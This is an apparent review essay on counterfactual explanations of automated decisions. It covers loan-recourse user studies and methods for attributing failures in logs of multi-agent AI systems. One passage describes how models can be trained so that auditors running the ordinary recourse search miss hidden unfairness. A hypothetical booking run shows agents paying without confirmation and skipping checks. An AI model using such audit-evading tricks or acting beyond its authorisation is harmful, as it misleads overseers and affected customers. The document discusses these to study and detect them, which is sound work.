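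**People don't simply prefer the smallest change.** Designers who look for the nearest alternative often assume that people will accept it and act on it. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this with 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. Participants submitted details of their work, education and housing for an imaginary application, and learned two weeks later that an AI system had refused it. Each then received five plans, based on the profiles of people with higher incomes. Some plans changed a single detail, such as hours worked from home, and others changed more than ten.

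Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the refusal, and whether they would carry it out. The size of the change made no difference to how reasonable the explanation seemed. Willingness to act fell as the changes grew, but soon levelled off. Once a plan involves several changes, adding a few more seems to make little difference to whether people would act on it.

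The comments help explain why small changes were not more convincing. The refusal seemed deserved when people saw a big gap between themselves and a successful applicant. One person, told to work from home slightly longer, wrote "Almost same" and gave the explanation the lowest possible rating. Another, told to move from a junior college education to a university one, asked "That's it?" By contrast, someone whose plan included rising from employee to company president gave the top rating, writing "The career is too different."

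The sceptics had a point, because none of these plans was a true counterfactual explanation. The imaginary lender refused every loan above a quarter of the applicant's income, and everyone had asked for a third. Working from home for longer would not have changed the decision, nor would the other listed changes unless they raised the applicant's income. Tominaga and colleagues deliberately left income out because otherwise every plan would have mentioned it. Their experiment is good evidence about which explanations people find believable. It also shows that people's belief in an explanation is a poor guide to its accuracy, since the explanations they accepted were no more accurate than the ones they rejected.

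This makes it hard for a single explanation to serve every purpose. People are most willing to make very small changes, but an explanation based on such a change can make the decision look arbitrary. For a borderline applicant, that impression may be accurate. Someone who misses a loan by one point on a bank's scale was nearly approved, and an explanation that made the refusal feel more deserved would leave them worse informed.

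In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed people's ratings of 30 counterfactual explanations. They excluded ten of the 206 participants. In one scenario, a 31-year-old woman who works 20 hours a week learns that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. Participants rated each explanation on overall satisfaction and on seven qualities, such as completeness and fairness.

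The best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility (whether a person could realistically make the change) and trust (belief that the change would bring about the result). With the other ratings held constant, an extra point for either was associated with about 0.36 of a point more satisfaction on a six-point scale. Completeness came third, at 0.17. All seven ratings together accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in satisfaction, and the five other than feasibility and trust accounted for 58% on their own.

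These figures support the view that people want explanations they can use. But the same person gave all eight ratings for each explanation, and most of the ratings rose and fell together. Someone who liked an explanation may have rated it higher on everything, so we can't conclude that making explanations more feasible would raise satisfaction by the amounts in the model. We can also learn little about understanding from the model, because people rated whether they had understood the wording but didn't have to predict or decide anything. Higher ratings for understanding the wording went with slightly lower satisfaction when the other qualities were held constant.

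### When a clear suggestion gets in the way

In the studies so far, the person's circumstances hardly affected which advice was best, but in real life they often do. An applicant may be unable to borrow less because the car they need has a fixed price, or unable to earn more because they look after a child, and the bank's data may not include either fact.

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, designed a task around this problem. Participants played career counsellors to students whose internship applications had failed. Each application listed four skills, rated from zero to five stars, and a participant could sign the student up for up to four courses, each worth one star. The aim was to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible, because the students were short of money and might lose their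 homes. The system that judged applications had data on the skills but not on the urgency or the course timetable.

Participants saw one of two explanations for the original rejection. The counterfactual showed a set of star ratings that would have succeeded. The other explanation, a list of "reason codes" (another name for principal reasons), ranked the three most important skills but did not show how many stars the student needed.

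In half the tasks, the student could finish the courses suggested by the counterfactual in two semesters. In the other half, the suggested courses took three semesters, although a different combination would have worked in two. The analysis of the first experiment included 100 participants. In a later experiment with 102 participants, people saw two counterfactuals instead of one.

| Explanation | Applications accepted | Semesters needed, suggestion fits timetable | Semesters needed, suggestion clashes with timetable |
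|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: one counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| First experiment: reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| Later experiment: two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| Later experiment: reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

A single counterfactual gave people no significant advantage in getting the student accepted. When its suggestion clashed with the timetable, most people followed it anyway, and the student waited almost the full three semesters. With reason codes, people found the faster route about half the time, even though only one of the seven successful combinations was fast enough. People's comments may explain the difference, since those given a counterfactual mostly described matching it, while those given reason codes more often mentioned time and looked for a substitute when the most important course came too late.

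Showing people two counterfactuals clearly raised the acceptance rate. It also helped in a set of tasks where one of the two fitted the timetable, because people usually noticed and chose that one. When neither fitted, people still tended to pick one.

Yet 74% of participants in the first experiment preferred the counterfactual to reason codes, and 75% in the later one preferred the pair of counterfactuals. People praised the counterfactuals for being specific and for making the task easier. Upadhyay and colleagues found a similar mismatch between preference and performance with a bar chart showing how much each skill mattered. About three-quarters of people preferred it to the plain ranking, but it did not improve acceptance rates and led to slightly slower plans when the timetable was awkward.

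The experiment has limits as a model of lending. Participants advised fictional students for a bonus of at most ten cents a task. A ranking of skills also works unusually well when there are only four and the system adds them up with fixed weights. If the importance of one input depended on the others, a ranking could mislead people badly. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that the failure they found is still likely to occur in practice, because real applicants have many more circumstances that an algorithm has no data on. That seems right, although how often it happens would depend on how many applicants have a reason to ignore the suggestion.

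The experiment also suggests a drawback to explanations that feel natural. People easily adopt a counterfactual that fits the way they think, and may then stop looking for others. If our loan applicant heard only "if you had asked for 10", they might never consider waiting six months and then borrowing the full 12, even if they could comfortably do so.

### How to test the other habits

None of these studies varied whether the event in an explanation was recent, exceptional or an action, so they can't show whether explanations that follow those three habits improve understanding, or even whether people like them more. The case for following these habits rests on experiments about how people imagine alternatives, which is a different task from learning how a system works.

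Comparing an explanation about the amount with one about the postcode would not be enough, because the two give people different information and either could do better depending on which cases the researchers chose for the test. Suppose a second applicant is identical to ours except for living in an unlisted postcode. The bank scores this person at 18 and approves the loan. Someone who has read the explanation about the postcode can predict this, but someone who has read the one about the amount can't. If the second applicant instead differed only in asking for 10, only the reader of the explanation about the amount could predict the decision.

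A fairer experiment would keep the decision and the explanation the same and change only the applicant's history:

- **Recent events:** the applicant moved into the listed postcode either last month or ten years ago. In both versions, the explanation is that the bank would have approved the loan for someone in an unlisted postcode.
- **Exceptional events:** the payment missed four months ago was either the applicant's first or one of many. In both versions, the explanation is that the bank would have approved the loan if the last missed payment had been ten months ago.
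- **Actions:** the application form suggested an amount. The applicant either raised it from 10 to 12 or left a suggested 12 unchanged. In both versions, the explanation is that the bank would have approved a request for 10.

The bank's formula uses none of these details, so the explanation is equally true and equally informative in each pair. Researchers could ask participants to rate the explanation, predict the bank's decisions on a varied set of new applications, and choose what the applicant should do next. If the recent move, the first missed payment and the raised request led to better predictions, that would be evidence for building explanations around people's habits. Higher ratings alone would not be enough, because people in the existing studies often preferred explanations that taught them no more than the alternatives.

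## Can an explanation exploit these habits, or correct them?

Our bank can avoid discussing its postcode list by telling the refused applicant, "If you had asked for 10 instead of 12, we would have approved your loan." This is true, and the applicant will probably find it convincing because they may already wish they had asked for less.

The applicant doesn't learn from this letter that someone with the same finances in an unlisted postcode could have borrowed the full 12 thousand. The bank's formula subtracts 6 points for a listed postcode and 3 for each thousand requested, so the postcode rule lowers the most this applicant can borrow by exactly 2 thousand. The letter advises them to reduce their request by that same amount, as though they had asked for too much.

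People also like explanations that mention something they can fix. In *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), a doctoral thesis, Dai asked people to choose between possible causes of a patient's symptoms. They preferred a disease that medication could treat to one with no known treatment, although having a treatment doesn't make a disease more likely. But they chose a simple explanation without a treatable cause over a complicated one with a treatable cause, so simplicity mattered even more. A letter that names one input the applicant can change appeals to both preferences.

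### Better thinking or overreliance?

Five of Dai's experiments tested whether an explanation from an AI system could persuade people to change a decision. They used a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 people for certain. Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose A. When the same options are described in terms of deaths, as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance of none, most people choose the gamble.

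After participants had made the typical choice, they learned that an AI system or a human expert recommended the other option. Byrne gives these approximate results:

| Who recommended the other option | Share of participants who switched |
|---|---|
| AI system, no explanation | a fifth to a quarter |
| AI system, counterfactual explanation | a third to nearly a half |
| human expert | about half |

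The counterfactual explanation was that previous outcomes would have been worse under the program the participant had chosen. Explanations of how outcomes could have been better were also persuasive. A causal explanation, that previous outcomes were good because of the recommended program, did not seem to persuade participants.

Byrne suggests that counterfactuals help people think through possibilities they had overlooked, for instance that saving 200 people for certain also means 400 certain deaths. If so, the people who switched were thinking better. But the two explanations also gave participants different information. Those told that A would have done worse learned how the two programs compared, whereas "the outcome was good because of B" leaves open that A would have done just as well. Participants also couldn't check the comparison, since nobody observes what A would have achieved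 when someone chose B.

The disease problem can't show whether switching was wise, because a one-third chance of saving all 600 people saves 200 on average, the same number as the certain option. Critics usually call people's choices inconsistent because people prefer certainty when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. A person who switched in both versions would still be inconsistent, but in the opposite direction.

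Group results can be misleading here. Suppose that 40% of the people who make the typical choice switch in each version. Then 60% would choose the certain option in the version about lives saved and 40% in the version about deaths, a gap of 20 percentage points instead of 100. The gap can shrink like this without anyone thinking harder, and it would disappear entirely if people decided whether to switch by tossing a coin.

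A better test needs an AI system that is sometimes wrong, so researchers can see whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications, after they had practised on eight others and seen the right answers. One group had no AI help. The others saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy, either alone or with one of four kinds of explanation. The counterfactual group saw three altered versions of each application.

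In their planned analysis, Cau and Spano did not find that any kind of explanation significantly improved people's decisions. In an exploratory analysis, they found that counterfactuals increased reliance on the AI when it was right, and they suggest that this may reduce overreliance.

Cau and Spano's figures suggest a slightly different conclusion, that counterfactuals mainly helped people when the AI was wrong. The study measured effects in log-odds, where 0 means no change. If its model uses wrong predictions as the baseline, which fits the other results, counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the AI was wrong and by 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03 when it was right. People who saw counterfactuals would then have had about 2.4 times the odds of overruling a wrong prediction, and almost unchanged odds of accepting a right one.

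That would be the opposite of overreliance. But it is one unplanned result, and the 0.84 narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance. The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer influence. People had about 3.4 times the odds of agreeing with the AI when its confidence was high. A company that only wanted agreement could get it more easily by displaying a high confidence score than by writing counterfactuals.

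The two sets of experiments may have produced different results because only Cau and Spano's participants could check the explanations against what they knew. They had each application in front of them and had practised with feedback. Dai's participants had no information about previous cases except what the AI provided. A refused applicant is usually closer to the position of Dai's participants, because the applicant sees one decision and knows nothing about the bank's other customers.

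### What a provider can control

A provider can also shape the model itself, in addition to choosing among true counterfactuals and adjusting how the algorithm weighs different changes. In 2021, Dylan Slack and colleagues trained models that seemed to offer different groups equally easy ways to get a better decision. But if someone slightly altered a person's data before searching for a counterfactual, the search found an easier option, with changes up to 20 times smaller in their experiments. A dishonest lender could make this alteration only for the groups it favoured, and an auditor who ran the ordinary search would not notice. The trick works because many algorithms start from the person's data and improve the answer step by step, so a slightly different start can lead to a very different result. Auditors could make it harder by starting the search from many nearby points.

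Altmeyer and colleagues developed a training method that makes a model rely less on features its owner has marked as unchangeable. In 2026 they warned that an owner could misuse the method to favour explanations based on features that some groups, such as underprivileged people, may find harder to change. Their examples are education and type of employment. They add that the problem is not specific to their method.

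Suppose our bank marked debt and loan amount as unchangeable and retrained its model. The new model would probably rely more on income, and more applicants would hear that they should have earned more. These explanations would be accurate, so an auditor who only compared them with the model would find no fault. The auditor would need to ask why the bank had marked loan amount as unchangeable. This steering is more serious than a selective letter because it affects who gets a loan.

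Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that explanations designed to give people feasible advice are open to "explanation hacking", and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. The bank's letter about asking for 10, for example, gives useful advice but does little for understanding. But an applicant who needs money this month still wants the advice, so it seems better to add to the letter than to remove the advice.

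A provider can also steer people unintentionally. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, a 2024 study of loan explanations by VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 69 of 252 participants were confused about why the suggested changes would help. Some explanations seemed backwards, for instance that the applicant should have asked for a larger loan. A few participants suspected that the system was "predatory" or "sketchy".

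Such a rule can have a sensible reason, as when a bank makes no profit on small loans. But a strange explanation can also be the first sign that a rule is foolish or unfair. A company that kept only the explanations its customers found natural would gradually remove these signs, even if it only wanted to please them.

### Correcting false beliefs about causes

People can also draw a false conclusion from a true explanation even when nobody is trying to steer them. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked people to advise Tom, a friend who wants a higher salary. All participants rated how strongly they would recommend nine changes, such as taking a master's degree, buying an office plant or renting a penthouse.

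One group received no other information. A second group learned that an AI system used these features to predict salaries and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also received a counterfactual explanation for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

That explanation is about the AI's prediction, not Tom's actual pay. An office plant might be more common among well-paid people without making anyone richer. Yet in the first experiment, with 93 participants, people who received explanations recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups. Their ratings of how well the features predict salary were not significantly higher than the second group's, so the difference doesn't seem to come from greater faith in the AI's predictions. The overall effect was fairly small, and it was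 absent for the master's degree and for a move between the public and private sectors, which people already thought worth recommending.

In a second experiment with 271 participants, half of each group also read a note. Those who had received explanations read that AI systems learn correlations, that the features might not cause higher salaries, and that the explanations also described correlations. The note reduced their recommendations to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. It made no significant difference to the other groups.

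This is the most direct evidence that a designer can correct a mistaken inference from a counterfactual. But the note was unusually prominent, because participants read it on a separate page and saw a reminder before they answered. It may also have been too blunt, since recommendations fell for almost every feature, not only the silly ones. Tešić and Hahn did not test a "because" explanation, so we can't tell whether the "if" wording caused the problem or whether any statement linking office plants to higher salaries would have caused it too.

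A bank would need to word such a note carefully. The AI in the experiment only predicted Tom's salary, but the bank's formula determines whether the applicant gets a loan, so asking for 10 would have changed the decision. A general warning about correlation might make the applicant doubt good advice.

The postcode explanation carries a different risk, because an applicant might conclude that people in their area are bad at repaying loans, or that moving house would make someone a safer borrower. A more useful note would be, "A different postcode would have changed our decision, but this does not mean that where you live affects whether you repay."

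### Giving a range instead of a single value

Most counterfactual explanations give one target value, such as an income of 33. Some newer methods instead give a range for each feature. VanNostrand and colleagues compared the two, using a method that guarantees approval for any application whose values all fall within the ranges. For example, one explanation gave either an income of $854 or a range from $412 to $1,013.

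Participants answered 12 questions about what would get an application approved, whether a new application would succeed, and which detail of an approved application was closest to causing a refusal. People who saw ranges got an average of 9.24 right, compared with 5.46 for people who saw single values, and also felt they understood the system better. The format of the explanation (table, sentence or chart) did not significantly affect the number of right answers.

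Participants' comments suggest why ranges helped. Of the 125 people who saw single values, 45 judged an application by how close it was to the suggested one. This is unreliable because a system may refuse one application and approve another that is further from the suggestion. Of the 127 people who saw ranges, 59 described checking whether the numbers fell within them.

A more recent experiment makes the case for ranges look weaker. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, divided 236 people into four groups, who saw an AI's estimates of house prices with no explanation, scores for the importance of each feature, single-value counterfactuals or ranges. The experiment had three parts:

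| Task | Ranges compared with no explanation | Single values compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| estimate the true price after seeing the AI's estimate and any explanation | significantly closer | no significant difference |
| predict the AI's estimate for a new house | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| choose whether to rely on the AI or on oneself | relied on the AI more often | no significant difference |

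Ranges did not do significantly better than single values in the first task, although Röber and colleagues describe them as clearly superior. The estimated improvements over no explanation were 0.164 for ranges and 0.123 for single values, on the same standardised scale. The improvement for ranges was statistically significant and the one for single values just missed the threshold, which is poor evidence of a difference between them. The benefit of single-value counterfactuals, which many designers take for granted, was too small or too uncertain to detect here.

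The second task probably explains why VanNostrand and colleagues found such a large effect. Their participants saw an explanation with every question and could often answer by checking a number against a range. Röber's participants had to predict the AI's estimate before they saw an explanation, so they had to rely on what they had learned from earlier houses. Ranges seem to make an explanation easier to use without teaching people much about the system.

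The third task does not show whether the extra reliance was good. People generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment, so trusting this AI was often sensible. But the AI was equally accurate for every group, and ranges might have increased trust in a less accurate AI just as much. The effect also disappeared in trials where participants could see only seven of the house's ten features.

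In the loan case, the bank could promise approval to anyone who has an income of at least 31.5, requests at most 11 and is otherwise like our applicant. The least favourable combination scores 63 − 10 − 33 + 4 − 6 = 18, so every combination in these ranges succeeds. But the applicant could also succeed by asking for 10 with an income of 30, which is below the income range. An applicant who thought the ranges were the only way to get approved might give up unnecessarily. The ranges also leave out the postcode. Ranges help people see how far to change an input, but someone still has to choose which inputs to include.

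### Showing a second alternative

Adding another counterfactual can address that problem more directly. According to VanNostrand and colleagues, Clara Bove and colleagues found in 2023 that people who saw several counterfactuals for loan decisions, instead of one, reported understanding the decisions better and did better on a test of their understanding. Dai's work on explanations of symptoms is also encouraging, because counterfactuals weakened people's strong preference for the simplest explanation.

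The benefit depends on which alternatives people see. Suppose the bank adds one more true statement to its letter about asking for 10:

| Added to "if you had asked for 10" | What the applicant can work out |
|---|---|
| nothing | a smaller loan would have succeeded |
| "if you had earned 33" | asking for 2 less does as much as earning 3 more |
| "if you had lived in an unlisted postcode" | the postcode rule reduced what they could borrow by 2 |

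The applicant can work out the last line because both changes are just large enough for approval, and the bank would have approved a request for 12 in one case but only 10 in the other. An algorithm that looks for diverse alternatives could easily choose the second pair, since income and loan size are different features. But both are familiar financial inputs, and the pair gives the applicant no reason to question the rules.

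To correct these habits, a designer would have to combine a change people readily imagine with one they tend to overlook. The first gives the applicant something to do, and the second shows them something about the system they probably wouldn't have considered.

Showing people two counterfactuals won't make them look for others. In the internship experiment described earlier, people who saw two usually chose between them even when neither suited the student's timetable. The evidence therefore supports using a second counterfactual to reveal something specific, but not to make people search more widely.

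**A semi-factual can correct a mistaken regret.** Suppose the applicant is dwelling on the payment they missed four months ago, but also missed one eight months ago. If they had made the recent payment, their score would have been 60 − 10 − 36 + 8 − 6 = 16, still short of 18. The bank could truthfully write, "Even if you had made that payment, we would still have refused."

Some evidence from psychology suggests that an explanation could correct these habits by telling people what would not have helped. In the study of the runner who took a painkiller, people thought the drug mattered less to her defeat if another painkiller would have had the same side effects. But they had no reason to doubt the story, whereas an applicant may distrust a bank that tells them what would not have helped.

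The bank's "even if" statement can also lead the applicant to conclude wrongly that the feature doesn't matter, as with the earlier statement about clearing half the debt. A safer letter would add that the last missed payment needed to be ten months old. The semi-factual would then correct the applicant's regret, and the counterfactual would show what the bank required.

Another option is to phrase the advice in terms of the future. Two of Dai's experiments compared counterfactual explanations with "prefactual" ones, which describe how things could turn out differently in future. Our example would change from "if you had asked for 10" to "if you ask for 10". Both kinds helped people understand a mock AI app equally well and left them equally satisfied. A designer who worries that applicants will dwell on their past choices can therefore probably use the future wording without making the explanation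 harder to understand.

### Letting people choose what to change

A provider could let applicants explore the system themselves instead of choosing the alternatives for them. This would limit the provider's power to steer applicants and would also suit people whose circumstances are missing from the data.

Earlier studies of interactive explanations had mixed results. In a 2019 study, people understood a student admissions system better when they could adjust sliders, but they also spent longer on the task. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues point out in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026) that people who use an interactive version often receive more information too. To separate the effect of control from that of information, they let all 64 participants generate as many sets of counterfactuals as they liked.

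Participants had 30 minutes to work out how a system classified data with features labelled only by letters. Settings determined which features the counterfactuals favoured or left out. One group had fixed settings, another had settings that the computer varied at random, and the third controlled the settings with sliders.

| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
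| score on a test of understanding, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| how well people felt they understood, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |

People with control explored more than people with fixed settings, but the groups did not differ significantly on the test. Those with control also found the task more frustrating and felt they understood the system less well. Kölmel and colleagues conclude that control changed how much people explored but not how much they learned.

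With only about 21 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The test may also have been too easy to reveal one, since every group scored well, and most participants already knew something about AI. But the results give designers little reason to expect sliders alone to help a bank's customers.

The study can't show how people's habits would affect what they explore, because a feature called "B" is neither recent nor exceptional, and nobody thinks of it as an action. It does offer a warning, because people who had control left out a feature about a third of the time, compared with 14% under the random settings. Kölmel and colleagues think people did this to simplify the task.

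Our applicant would probably do the same and leave out their postcode, because they can't easily move house. They would then never discover the postcode rule, however much they explored income, debt and loan size. The bank could avoid this by letting applicants exclude a feature from the advice while still showing them whether changing it would have changed the decision.

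## Which step should an explanation point to when an AI agent fails?

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching the web, running code or making payments. Our bank's formula takes all its inputs at once, but an agent leaves a log of who did what and in what order. People who oversee agents therefore explain failures from a record in which actions and recent events stand out.

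Suppose a customer asks a team of agents for a flight on 12 May, and the team buys a ticket for 21 May. The log has five steps:

1. The planner misreads the date and writes down 21 May.
2. The search agent looks for flights on 21 May.
3. The airline's booking tool times out, and the search agent tries again successfully.
4. The checker approves the price and baggage allowance but doesn't compare the flight's date with the request.
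5. The payment agent buys the ticket without asking the customer to confirm.

The team would not have bought the wrong ticket if the planner had read the date correctly, if the checker had compared the dates, or if the payment agent had asked first. Without the timeout, the team would have bought the same wrong ticket slightly sooner.

### The earliest decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a definition that much later work has adopted. Let τ be the record of a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t, replace it with a correct action, keep the earlier steps as they were and let the later ones adjust. If τ′ is the resulting run, the mistake is a decisive error when

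Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

When a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. In the booking run, steps 1, 4 and 5 are decisive errors, so this rule gives step 1. Searching for 12 May at step 2 would also have averted the failure, but step 2 isn't a decisive error because the search agent did what the planner asked.

The definition is less clear about how the later steps adjust. Zhang and colleagues say these steps change "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make even the timeout decisive, because a run with no timeout and a faultless checker would succeed. We can single out a step only if we assume that later agents respond to the correction but otherwise behave as they would have without it.

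Choosing the earliest error is also a convention. It gives a single answer and often identifies the source of a problem, but correcting step 4 would have prevented this failure just as surely as correcting step 1.

### Which step would people undo?

No study appears to have given people an agent's log and asked them to complete "if only", so any link to mutability is an inference from experiments on stories and games. The temporal order effect and the action effect both favour step 5, because the payment came last and is the most obvious action in the log. The exceptionality effect favours step 3, because the timeout is the only event that looks unusual. But undoing the timeout wouldn't have helped, and people usually want an alternative that improves the outcome. Step 3 is probably most tempting to a reader who skims the log.

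The missing safeguard at step 4 may be the easiest to overlook, because the log records only what the checker did. But people notice a failure to act when they expected action, as they do from a checker.

People may also agree with the earliest-error rule, because they tend to undo the first cause in a chain. Here, the misread date led to the wrong search, which led to the wrong purchase. Their agreement would depend on whether they see the log as a chain. An entry such as "searched for 21 May because the planner had written 21 May" makes the connection obvious, but a list of timestamps with a timeout in the middle doesn't.

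### Rules that pick a different step

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They define the decisive step as the first change to the company's database after which the correct actions can no longer achieve the goal, rather than as the earliest error. In the booking run, the decisive step is step 5, because the team could have started again at any time before it paid.

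Many failures have no decisive step for an explanation to point to. The agent stops, or hands the customer to a human, while the goal is still within reach. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failed runs and found a verifiable decisive step in only 66 of them (11%). The share was 36% for the airline runs and 2% for the shop runs.

For the other runs, they label the point where the agent gave up. Omissions need some such convention because an agent that never issues a refund fails to issue it at every step. But this one pushes the labels toward late steps. In three sets of runs where omissions were common, a rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, matched the label 67% to 96% of the time. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only failures with a verified decisive step, simple rules based on position did about as well as random guessing.

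*DeFA* (2026) describes another approach, in which a language model compares the steps that qualify and picks the one that explains the failure most directly. In one example, an error passes from step 12 to step 16 and then to step 19. The method picks step 16, which matches the benchmark's label.

Human experts don't apply the earliest-error rule strictly either. Zhang and colleagues told their three annotators that if several agents made mistakes, they should choose the agent whose mistake was most serious, and then one of that agent's steps. An annotator who thought skipping a check was worse than misreading a date would choose step 4 of the booking run. The annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

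*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept experts' disagreements about which steps contributed to a failure instead of resolving them. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. Some disagreements were about strategy, such as whether agents should have searched the web before writing code. Many failures may therefore have no single right step for an explanation to name.

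### How well do automated methods find the step?

Zhang and colleagues also created Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs, 126 with short logs of up to 10 steps and 58 with mostly longer logs of up to 130. They asked GPT-4o to find which agent made the error and at which step. The best method for each task named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2%, averaged over four settings. Showing the model the whole log worked better for finding the agent, and showing it one step at a time generally worked better for finding the step.

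Results have improved a lot since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the visible failure and traces information backwards through the log. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. The model then judges, for each of up to four candidate steps, whether repairing it would have prevented the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply prompts newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

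| Method | Short logs: right agent | Short logs: right step | Long logs: right agent | Long logs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole log (2025) | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| Liao and colleagues, using GPT-4o (2026) | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5, simple prompt (2026) | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

A better procedure seems to have made an old model perform about as well as a new one. The comparison is rough, however, because, judging by their percentages, Zheng and colleagues tested only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. With 28 logs, one answer changes the score by almost four percentage points.

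Even the best of these methods gives an overseer the wrong step in most long logs. Naagarajan and Streif report that always naming the last step, regardless of the log's content, is right for 12% of the long logs, which is more than either 2025 method in the table achieves.

Recent methods have reduced token use more than they have improved accuracy. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) traced handoffs between agents back from the final result, so the model read fewer irrelevant records. They tested the method on Who&When and on 1,140 runs that averaged 156 steps. It found the exact step 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points more often than the most accurate rival in each setting, while using 66% to 90% fewer tokens.

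High scores can also be misleading. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, plants an error at a known step, so it doesn't need human judgment. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that the planted errors left traces. In 311 runs of an agent playing a text game, a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step in isolation found every error, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found between 56% and 59%. The classifier could not have compared a step with anything before it, which is necessary to notice that 21 May is not what the customer asked for.

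### Reading the log or replaying the run

Most of these methods have a model read the log and judge which correction would have made the run succeed, but nobody runs the corrected version. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a judge that only reads a finished log can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it. For example, a judge may find the timeout in the booking run suspicious without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

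Engineers can test whether a step was decisive by replaying the run. They restore the system to its state just before the step, change one thing and let the agents continue. If they remove a timeout and the agents still buy the wrong ticket, the timeout was not decisive.

Agents make partly random choices, so a single replay may succeed or fail by luck. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore repeats each replay many times. One of its methods has the same agent decide again at a step, instead of correcting that step, and then make new decisions at every later step. It measures how often the run still fails.

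Suppose the planner misreads 10% of dates, the checker skips the date half the time, and the payment agent always pays once the checker approves. A checker that does compare the dates always catches the error. Repeated replays of our failed run would then give these results:

| Agents decide again from | Runs that still fail |
|---|---|
| step 1 (planner) | 10% × 50% = 5% |
| step 2 (search) | 50% |
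| step 3 (timeout) | 50% |
| step 4 (checker) | 50% |
| step 5 (payment) | 100% |

The timeout did no harm, but replaying from it halves the failure rate because the checker gets another chance to look at the date. Shah solves this by choosing the latest step from which deciding again still makes a clear difference, which here is step 4.

This answer differs from the earliest-error rule partly because Shah prefers late steps, and partly because the two methods compare what happened with different alternatives. Zhang and colleagues' definition replaces a mistake with a correct action, so step 5 counts as decisive. In Shah's replay, the alternatives are what this particular payment agent might have done, and the agent would have paid every time.

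Shah also addresses failures that need several mistakes at once. Correcting any one of steps 1, 4 and 5 prevents the booking failure, so testing them separately gives each step full credit and counts one failure three times. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging the difference each step makes over all possible orders of adding the mistakes to a faultless run. Each of the three steps would then get a third of the credit. In an artificial test with two joint causes and one irrelevant step, Shah's method gave 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, close to the correct values of 0.455, 0.455 and 0. Shah has validated the approach only on artificial cases.

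Replays can be wrong too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system whose tools failed at random, and continued each one with a fixed script instead of a language model. Copies restored from the same saved state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, so different tool calls failed after restoration. When the researchers also saved that position, every copy matched the original run.

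If an engineer corrects the planner and replays the booking run, the same fault might make the payment time out instead of the search, and the engineer could mistake the result for an effect of the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found several methods that replay runs, but no reports of how closely an unchanged replay matched the original.

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) object in *Who Broke the System?* that replays give unstable answers because one change alters later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents. They have a model reason about the correction instead of replaying the run. But a real correction would have the same effects, so a model that ignores them isn't more accurate. Repeated replays at least show how much the answer varies.

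A more serious limit is that agents take actions that nobody can reverse. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of sending an email and deleting a file. An airline won't sell and cancel the same seat a hundred times for a test, so engineers would need a simulated booking system, and the result would be only as reliable as the simulation.

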